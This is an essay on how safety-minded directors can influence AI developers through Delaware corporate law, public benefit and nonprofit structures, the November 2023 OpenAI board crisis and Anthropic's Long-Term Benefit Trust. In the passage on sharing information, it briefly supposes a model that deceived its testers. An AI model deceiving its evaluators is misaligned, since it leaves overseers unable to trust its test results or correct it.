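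Hendrycks may still have had some influence. Without him, xAI might have skipped the tests for dangerous capabilities or published nothing. In 2024 Musk also supported a Californian AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed. A group linked to Hendrycks's nonprofit had sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks may have helped persuade Musk, though Musk had been calling for AI regulation for years. An adviser to one powerful person can perhaps change that person's mind on a public question more easily than he can get a company to finish its paperwork before a rushed launch.

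## What the law lets a safety-minded director do

Unlike an adviser, who can only try to persuade the people in charge, a director has a vote. But she also has legal duties, which many people believe oblige her to make as much money as possible for shareholders. If they did, a funder would gain very little by getting a safety-minded person onto a board.

Suppose a frontier developer has finished a new model. Two of its five directors want to release it, and two want six more months of safety tests. The fifth, whom a philanthropist worried about AI risk nominated, casts the deciding vote to wait. The delay costs the company $1 billion, and a shareholder sues her in Delaware. Her legal risk depends on whether the company is an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation or a nonprofit, but in all three it is lower than one might expect.

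### Caution as a business decision

Directors of an ordinary corporation owe it two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation, not for themselves or anyone else. When a shareholder sues over a decision, the court applies the business judgment rule and presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. If the shareholder can't rebut that presumption, the court asks only whether the decision was one logical way to pursue the company's objectives (*In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, Laster, 2013). Laster wrote as a judge on the Court of Chancery, which hears most such lawsuits in Delaware.

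The director can meet this test by citing risks to the company rather than to humanity. A dangerous model might expose the company to lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke a ban. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after its listing, worth roughly $1.1 trillion at the offer price. If a six-month delay reduced the chance of a disaster that would destroy a company of that value by 0.1 percentage points, it would save shareholders an expected $1.1 billion, slightly more than the delay cost. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, but the court would not check her calculation.

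This reasoning has a limit, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however many other people a disaster harms. If the same delay cost $50 billion, it would be a very bad deal for shareholders, even if it was good for the world. The director would then need another business reason for the delay or have to admit that she was putting the public first.

Directors also decide how long shareholders should wait for a return. Laster cites a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that choosing the time frame for a company's goals is part of the board's job and may not be delegated to shareholders. Even if most shareholders wanted the model released tomorrow, the directors could refuse.

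A written report from an independent evaluator would help a safety-minded director both in the boardroom and in court. Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. If she is sued, the company may pay her legal costs during the case, and generally has to reimburse them if she wins. Many charters also exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so she is much more likely to be removed from the board than to have to pay out of her own savings.

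### Where that defence runs out

The best-known limit comes from a dispute over craigslist, a classified advertising website. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (Chandler, 2010) describes a very profitable company whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service. They charged for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and offered almost everything else for free. eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004 and launched a competing site three years later.

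The two men, who were also directors, responded with a rights plan that would have stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its stake hard to sell as a single block. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, struck the plan down. He found that they had really wanted to punish eBay for competing, and that they had made no serious attempt to show that the culture made money for shareholders. He admired their wish to serve communities, but wrote that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

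This case shows something narrower than a duty to maximise profit, though people sometimes cite it as proof of one. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and he noted that the two men could keep the company as it was while they controlled it. He reviewed the rights plan more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors who resist a shareholder may be protecting themselves. A court would usually treat a decision to delay a product as an ordinary business decision and review it less strictly.

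A safety-minded director's legal risk comes from how she explains her decisions. She is safe if she believes, with some evidence, that customers will pay more to a company they trust, but testifying that the company should accept being permanently poorer for the good of the world would get her into trouble. Directors therefore have a legal reason to describe moral decisions as commercial ones. That description is often honest at an AI company, since a disaster would also be bad for business, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell what a board would do if moral and commercial considerations conflicted.

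eBay lost one part of the case, and this matters to anyone who buys shares to get a board seat. Craigslist had three directors and cumulative voting, so eBay needed slightly more than 25% of the votes to be sure of electing one. The two men issued themselves new shares that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just below that level. Chandler cancelled those shares. But he let the company stagger its elections so that only one seat came up each year, and to be certain of a single seat eBay would have needed more than half the votes. It had paid $32 million for its stake. The court protected the value of that investment much better than the seat that came with it.

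The argument from long-run value is weakest when a company is up for sale, because shareholders who accept cash no longer benefit if caution makes the company more valuable later. In a sale, a court requires directors to show that they acted reasonably to get the best value available, though Laster notes that this may mean not selling. A board that chose a careful buyer offering $90 billion over a careless one offering $100 billion would struggle to defend that choice on behalf of the departing shareholders.

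Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. This may overstate the pressure, because Delaware boards that have not decided to sell can sometimes turn down even a generous bid. But he is right that directors are under pressure to accept high offers, and that pressure would come at a bad time for an AI company that had run short of money.

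### The philanthropist's nominee

A director chosen by an investor still owes her loyalty to the corporation, and the Trados case shows what can happen when the investor wants something different. Trados made translation software and had several venture capital investors, whose contracts let them choose directors and gave them first claim on the proceeds of a sale. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. The investors received $52.2 million, managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan the board had adopted to encourage a sale, and the ordinary shareholders received nothing.

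One of those shareholders sued. Laster held that the directors' duty was to maximise the company's value for the ordinary shareholders, who are paid last, and not to protect the investors' special contractual rights. Three directors also owed loyalty to the venture funds that had chosen them, but under Delaware law a director's duty to one organisation does not reduce her duty to another. Laster found that six of the seven directors had some conflict of interest, so they lost the protection of the business judgment rule and had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

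They succeeded because the ordinary shares had been worthless before the sale under the company's own business plan. But the judgment came eight years after the sale. A director with a conflict of interest has to defend the substance of a decision that a judge would otherwise leave alone, though the conflict alone does not make her liable.

The philanthropist's nominee may share his views on the dangers of AI and argue for them at every meeting, but she may not vote for a delay on his instructions. If he also owned a large part of a competitor that would gain from the delay, her vote would resemble those of the Trados directors, especially if he paid her salary. If all he wants is for humanity to survive, it's harder to see a conflict. The Delaware Code currently defines a material interest as a benefit that the company's shareholders don't generally share. Shareholders presumably want to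 survive too, though this reading of the rules is untested.

A 2025 amendment to the Delaware Code helps her a little. Being nominated by an interested person is no longer enough by itself to show that a director who approved a transaction was conflicted. In a listed company, directors who meet the stock exchange's standard of independence also get a strong presumption in their favour. An independent expert whom the philanthropist recommended would therefore be safer than one of his employees.

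Directors have to be more careful about sharing information. Two of the Trados directors sent their funds regular assessments of the company's revenue, managers and prospects. Venture funds expect such reports, and in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) the Court of Chancery accepted that a shareholder is generally entitled to know what its designee knows if everyone understands that the designee represents the shareholder. The shareholder still has to keep the information confidential. eBay's deal with craigslist required it to protect craigslist's secrets as carefully as its own, and craigslist later sued eBay for allegedly misusing them.

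A philanthropist may want the information for different purposes than a venture fund would. Suppose the nominee learns that a model deceived its testers. She can give the board her view of this, and her agreement may let her tell the philanthropist about it. But she normally can't pass the test results to the safety researchers he funds, who could make the most use of them. A funder who wants a seat mainly to keep the wider field informed should try to negotiate a written right to share such information, though the company will probably refuse.

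### Permission to put the public first

A director of a public benefit corporation can be franker about her reasons. She has to balance shareholders' returns against other interests, so a delay doesn't need to earn back its cost. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, she satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". She could vote for a $1 billion delay and say openly that she did it for the public. She could probably vote for the $50 billion delay too, if the danger were serious and the board had studied it.

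Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If she has no other conflict, failing to balance the interests properly is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. Companies can exempt directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a court would rarely make an honest director pay damages for a badly balanced decision, though it might still block the decision.

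Being a public benefit corporation also helps in a sale. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that these companies need not get the highest reasonable price when they are for sale. The board in the earlier example could therefore probably choose the careful buyer at $90 billion. Courts have issued very few other rulings on these companies, and in 2017 the online marketplace Etsy gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming one.

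The law also protects careless directors. If the nominee had lost the vote and the company had released the model, the directors who outvoted her would have had the same defence. They would only have needed to be informed, free of conflicts, and to have reached a view of the balance that a sensible person might share. Competent people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so the defence covers almost any release that a frontier developer is likely to consider.

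OpenAI's for-profit company has a stricter rule. CNA reports that the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security, a term that state attorneys general sought when OpenAI restructured in 2025. A director there who voted for the delay would not have to weigh shareholders' interests against the mission, provided the question really was one of safety.

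The law also requires the board to report to shareholders at least every two years on its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, and the facts about how well it has done. A safety-minded director could use this to get the board to adopt a measurable standard, such as completing a particular set of tests before every release. But the board chooses its own standards and, unless the charter or bylaws require it, does not have to publish the report or have it audited. Because benefit to humanity has no accepted measure as profit does, a board with that aim has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as success.

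Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested before the listing that some investors may pay less for shares in such a company. If there was a discount, it didn't stop Anthropic from selling its shares above the range it first proposed. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. A delay that cost $1 billion would be a fairly mild test, since that is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's value at the offer price.

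### What $2 million buys

Shareholders need 2% of a private company's shares to sue over this balance. In a listed company as large as Anthropic, they need only $2 million worth, which is 24,097 shares at the $83 offer price. By Freedom Bunker's share count, that is about one in every 550,000 shares, while 2% of the company would be 264 million shares, worth about $21.9 billion.

The listing therefore made the right to sue far easier to obtain. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth $19.3 billion, and even Jaan Tallinn would have needed allies to reach it. Now one moderately rich critic could buy enough shares, or a few dozen Anthropic employees could pool theirs.

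Critics who sued over the release of a dangerous model would probably lose. They would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could have agreed with the decision. Each side would call respected experts, and having such experts on their side would be almost enough for the directors to win. The directors could also cite the company's own safety tests, which the critics might never have seen in full.

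Shareholders who bring a derivative lawsuit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision. A critic who buys $2 million of shares after a reckless release is generally too late to sue over it. Shareholders must also usually ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be pointless. Any damages go to the company, not to the people the model harmed. An injunction issued after a model's release may achieve little, especially if users have already downloaded the model.

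With the same $2 million, shareholders who want faster releases can sue over caution. They face the same legal standard and would probably lose too. But shareholders who feel they have lost money are easier to find than shareholders who will pay lawyers to protect strangers, so directors may hear more often from the first group. Critics may still find a lawsuit worthwhile if it gets far enough to make internal documents public, or if the threat of one leads a board to keep better records of its reasons.

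### Nonprofit directors

Craigslist's two controlling shareholders could have avoided their problem by setting up a charity. A nonprofit's directors must serve its charitable purpose, and no shareholders have a claim on its profits. The Delaware Code applies most of the usual board rules to nonprofits, including majority voting and the protection for directors who rely on experts.

If the developer were a nonprofit whose purpose was to make AI benefit humanity, the director could defend her vote as doing her job. The lost $1 billion would still matter, because the nonprofit could have spent it on safety research or anything else that served its purpose. She should be able to explain why six months of tests was the better use. But nobody could complain that she had taken money that belonged to them.

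Her position gets more complicated if the nonprofit controls a for-profit company, as OpenAI's does, and she sits on both boards, because her duties then depend on which board she is voting on. She serves the charity's purpose when she votes as its director, but the company's legal form and charter determine her duties when she votes on the company's board. Investors may also have contracts that neither board can ignore.

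The state attorney general is the main enforcer of a charity's purpose. Donors usually can't sue over how a charity spends an unrestricted gift, and the public usually can't sue at all. Attorneys general have small staffs to oversee thousands of charities, and they are much more likely to act when insiders enrich themselves or a charity sells its assets than when its directors misjudge a technical risk. They would have no obvious reason to object to the director's vote for a delay, and they probably wouldn't notice if she had voted to release the model too early.

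Of the three forms, a nonprofit gives a cautious director the most legal freedom, but almost nobody has the means to correct her if she is wrong. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that calls a similar danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warns that such guardians may harm investors and also defeat their own purpose. For example, a board that stopped a careful developer for too long could increase AI risk by leaving the field to careless ones.

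### Duties that favour caution

The rules described so far mostly permit caution, but one part of the duty of loyalty comes closer to requiring it. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, the Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can also breach their duty by ignoring the warnings the system produces.

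This duty became more demanding in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was the company's most important legal risk, but the board had no committee to oversee it and no regular process for hearing about it. A shareholder could make a similar argument about the board of a frontier developer that never asked to see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

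Such a suit would be hard to win because the shareholder has to prove bad faith. A board that set up a mediocre system and read its reports would usually avoid liability. Delaware courts have also applied the duty mainly to breaches of the law, and have been reluctant to extend it to business risks that turn out badly. If no statute forbids releasing a particular model, doing so may count as a business risk, however frightening. Laws that require safety tests or incident reports would make the duty stronger, because directors could not knowingly let the company ignore them.

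Even so, this duty gives a lone director some leverage. If she puts a specific warning in the minutes, such as a failed test that managers want to overlook, her colleagues can no longer claim they did not know. They can still outvote her, but they will want a good answer on record, and their lawyers will probably tell them to get one. Doing this loses her some goodwill, so she can't do it at every meeting.

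She could also ask for a safety committee. Delaware law allows a board committee to consist of a single director and to use nearly all of the board's powers, so a board could in principle let one person decide whether the company releases a model. The same majority could withdraw that power at any time unless the charter protected it. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would make at least one director responsible for asking about safety, though committee members who agreed with management might ask few questions.

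### Conflicts that remove informed directors

Few people understand frontier AI well enough to question managers about it, and many of them work for a competitor, invest in one, or are married to someone who runs one. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore exclude some of the people who would make the best safety-minded directors.

The strictest limit is section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal competition law. It bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations once both exceed a fairly low size threshold, unless their competing sales are very small. It applies without proof that the person did any harm. A safety expert could not sit on the boards of both OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic to encourage them to slow down together, even if both invited her. Regulators would be suspicious of an agreement to slow down even if the companies shared no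 director.

Regulators argue that an organisation can break the ban even if it places a different representative on each board. In January 2025 the FTC and the Department of Justice also told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that calling someone an observer does not necessarily avoid the ban, though they took no position on the facts of the case. A philanthropist with a nominee on the board of one frontier developer would therefore need legal advice before seeking even an observer's seat at another.

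Directors who have broken no rule may also leave because of conflicts of interest. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who was well placed to understand OpenAI's business, left its board in March 2023, saying his venture capital firm was investing in companies that used OpenAI's technology. In 2022 he had also helped found Inflection AI, which was building its own chatbot. Holden Karnofsky had already left OpenAI's board because of his family's connection to Anthropic.

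A director with a conflict can sometimes stay on the board and withdraw from particular decisions. If she discloses her interest, the directors who have no conflict can approve a transaction that affects it. This works well for a single contract, but a director with close ties to a competitor would have to sit out any board discussion of a major release, a new investor or how fast to move, which are the decisions a safety-minded funder wanted her there for.

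## The test of November 2023 at OpenAI

A director can lose even with no conflict of interest, a sound legal position and a board majority. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, the movement that also produced Open Philanthropy. Within five days, Altman was back and three of the four directors had lost their seats.

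### How the board came to have the votes

The board had six members that week. Altman and board chair Greg Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three directors were independent. Holden Karnofsky had brought in Toner as his replacement, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had joined in 2018, and Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.

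Fan and Nguyen explain that the nonprofit governed OpenAI's for-profit business and that its directors had to put the mission ahead of investors' profits. This gave the directors formal control of the whole company. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI.

Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the record of his questioning in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he thought it wasn't feasible until several directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023. His side had four votes, which would have been one short of a majority on a board of nine.

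Toner's vote therefore mattered, because the six directors would have split three to three if one of Altman's allies had taken Karnofsky's seat. This is the clearest traceable effect of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, even though the grant came with no published right to choose a successor. Toner's position was also insecure. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director, talked to Altman about asking her to leave, and at one point supported the idea. The independent directors may have felt they had to act while they still had a majority.

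Board members asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. It accused Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

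### From the dismissal to the return

The four directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. They didn't consult Microsoft. Murati phoned its chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

The board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired and published its decision immediately. OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. Piedmont Exedra reports that the vote was 4–0. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an executive. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a handful of other researchers.

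By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and whoever followed him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. That is an average of more than $32 million for each of about 770 employees.

That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's management. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the keenest. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly called this false, saying that she had not made the call happen and that the others had not favoured a merger. Sutskever did not know who had approached whom. Both agree that the call took place, and the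 talks ended very quickly. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger, because its investment agreement gave it a veto.

On Sunday night the board refused to take Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

In a letter that appeared on Monday, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people had signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had apologised for his part in the dismissal. Investors were exploring legal action, and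 worried customers were contacting Anthropic and other competitors.

The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and the new board would investigate what had happened. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

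### Why legal control was not enough

The directors had the right to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for the person they chose. OpenAI depended on its researchers and on computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so once it offered the staff jobs, they could have continued much the same work there under the same leader, without a nonprofit board.

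During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was a reasonable reading of a charity's duties, though it shocked many people. The nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to keep a company alive. Someone who feared a race to build dangerous AI might even have preferred to see OpenAI's researchers scatter. Microsoft's offer to hire them weakened Toner's argument, because they would probably have moved together. If the directors had held out, they would have kept control of a much weaker OpenAI while most of its researchers built the same systems elsewhere.

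Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was arranging to buy shares from them at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would have put that sale in doubt. Thrive also led the investors trying to bring Altman back. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that the nonprofit's original employees had moved to the for-profit company. Few OpenAI employees had a financial reason to defend the nonprofit.

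Money was only part of the reason for the revolt. A Microsoft executive wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. It must also have been hard to refuse to sign a letter that 97% of one's colleagues had signed. But signing carried little risk once Microsoft had promised jobs, and the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The directors were at first prepared to test the threat, but they settled before doing so, so nobody knows how many employees would have left.

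The board also failed to explain itself. Its statement gave no example of Altman's lack of candour, and Nadella testified in 2026 that he never got a more specific reason. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, when she told a podcast that he had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it outright (Fortune (2024)). The directors may have kept quiet to avoid a lawsuit or to protect executives who had complained in confidence, but employees deciding whether to sign the letter had heard mostly from Altman's side.

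### Whether safety was the reason

After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately and that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him.

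Toner's account largely agrees. She denied the popular theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board, and at the trial she described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than a single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior executives had raised.

Still, some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment that was not conducive to developing safe artificial general intelligence. He also wrote that Altman had misled Murati about whether a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified on the assumption that this allegation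 was true. He said a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

The evidence for the allegation was thin. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. He had believed Murati and never asked Kwon. His testimony suggests that the allegation was serious enough to investigate but that the directors had not done so.

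The release of ChatGPT is an easier case, because both sides agree that the directors got no specific notice. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. For a director who was there to reduce risk, honesty and safety were hard to separate, because she couldn't ask for more tests of a product if nobody told her it was about to be released.

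WilmerHale was therefore probably right that no particular danger caused the dismissal, though its summary can give the impression that safety was irrelevant. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a board blocked a specific model for failing a specific test. Employees might support directors who could show them the failed test, or they might side with management again, since Fan and Nguyen note that the letter's signatories rejected the claim that OpenAI was moving too fast.

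### The argument that the board prepared badly

Nadella told the court that the old board's handling of the dismissal was "amateur city". He had obvious reasons to dislike it, but Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, similarly testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever had thought that employees would not feel strongly either way.

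Several of these mistakes look avoidable. The memo named people who could confirm or correct its claims, but Sutskever didn't speak to the ones he was asked about and didn't recall the directors discussing whether to do so. If the board had collected signed statements from several executives, it could have published examples, or at least shown them privately to Microsoft and the senior staff.

The board could also have settled beforehand what Murati was willing to say in public. She had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors had made her interim chief executive, yet within three days she had signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that when Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Settling her position first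 would either have given the directors a credible ally or shown them that they needed a different successor.

Almost any board in this position would face other difficulties. A long investigation gives the chief executive time to hear of it and rally support, or to get a hostile director removed, so the directors' secrecy was not simply incompetence. Warning Nadella early might have helped, but Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and he might have told Altman. Preparation also could not have changed the staff's financial stake in OpenAI, which the three independent directors did not share.

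The way Toner got her seat also caused a problem for the board. Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, and her brother Dario both took part in the call about a merger. OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about these family ties two years later. There is no public evidence that Toner acted for Anthropic, and she says she did not bring about the call. But an employee who already distrusted the directors could easily suspect them of helping a competitor. An independent expert with no connection to Karnofsky would have been more likely to be believed.

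With better preparation, the directors might have split the staff and kept enough of them to keep OpenAI working. Microsoft is much less likely to have stayed out of it. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to go to Microsoft's competitors, and he would have worried about that however carefully the board had gathered its evidence.

### The argument that seats are worthless

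Fan and Nguyen think the episode "effectively" ended the board's ability to act independently, because it showed that investors and employees could override it. The way Altman chose the new directors supports their view. On 21 November he discussed candidates by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes an unredacted version of the messages, in which the executives rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

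None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety. Asked why, he said he didn't think safety had been the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to make sure it didn't "blow up". He pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. That is true, but Microsoft had a say in choosing the directors even though it had no vote, while the director whose seat began with Open Philanthropy's grant was on her way out.

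The board still had some bargaining power, and the departing directors won concessions in exchange for leaving. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and accepted an investigation into his conduct. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Summers got one although Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered him too unpredictable and the choice too risky. Altman told Microsoft that he disliked the arrangement but would accept it to save the company.

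Dismissing a popular founder is one of the hardest things a board can do. A director who asks for another month of tests doesn't threaten the value of anyone's shares or give staff a reason to revolt. The events of November 2023 are good evidence against relying on a board seat to win an open fight with the chief executive, but weak evidence about the quieter influence Karnofsky hoped to have.

### What lasted

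The third view is that the directors changed OpenAI even though Altman returned as chief executive. When the WilmerHale review ended, the company announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees. In 2024 it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, to the board, and he became chair of the board's safety and security committee. Altman left that committee the same year.

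The dismissal also led to years of scrutiny. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all gave evidence for the Musk trial in 2026, and the public learned far more about how OpenAI's board worked than it knows about any other frontier developer's board. Musk lost, but Altman first had to answer detailed accusations of dishonesty in front of a jury. That experience may lead him to keep the directors better informed, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether he does.

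Other changes went the opposite way. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control extremely powerful AI, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024. At the end of that year it disbanded Campbell's team, which had studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and she left too. OpenAI might have made these decisions anyway as it concentrated on products, but the directors most likely to object had already left.

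Under the terms of OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, investors could take their money back or renegotiate the price if the nonprofit board did not give up control within two years. They already had a financial reason to want this, because the old structure capped their returns, but they had also learned in November 2023 that the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without warning.

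The nonprofit ended up with more than those terms envisaged, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan and OpenAI made concessions in its 2025 restructuring. People who think Altman's dismissal did some good count these concessions among its results. The link is plausible, since the dismissal had made it widely known that a charity was supposed to control OpenAI. But the attorneys general would have had to examine a deal of this size even without the dismissal.

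## Control written into the charter: Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Some people worried about AI would rather not rely on investment for influence over safety, because someone with more money could outbid them. They would instead give the final say over a developer to people who can't sell it, can't lose it through dilution and don't get richer by using it badly. The concessions that the attorneys general won from OpenAI rest on the same idea. A company can give people this kind of control by writing rights into its charter that don't depend on how much anyone has invested. Anthropic gave such rights to a trust, and OpenAI gave them to a nonprofit.

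### The trust as Anthropic designed it

The documents for Anthropic's Series A in 2021 included an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. Tallinn and the other investors in that round therefore bought their shares on terms that would later let a separate body choose some of the directors. The committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the plan.

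Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who had no part in it. A model can harm people who never used it. Unlike customers, they had no chance to refuse the deal, and unlike shareholders, they have no power over the company's directors. Anthropic therefore created a trust that holds Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim is the same as the company's.

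The trust has five seats. Trustees own no shares, receive none of the profits and are paid only for their time. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected new members themselves. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

Management has some role in this process. Anthropic says the trustees choose new members "in consultation with the company", and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Nothing public suggests that she can veto a trustee, but she will know who the candidates are before they are appointed, and the trustees may prefer to avoid a quarrel.

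The trust's power grew in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. In late 2023 the trust controlled one of five board seats, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Anthropic had promised the trust would control a majority within four years. Investors who joined in the 2023 round or later also got the right to elect one director together.

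Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included what it called failsafe provisions so that it could correct mistakes. Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without their consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust became more powerful. Anthropic did not give the figures when it announced the provisions, and critics complained that outsiders could not judge how secure the trust was. The criticism was fair, because the trust would be almost worthless in a serious dispute if two or three large shareholders could remove its powers, but very strong if almost every shareholder had to agree.

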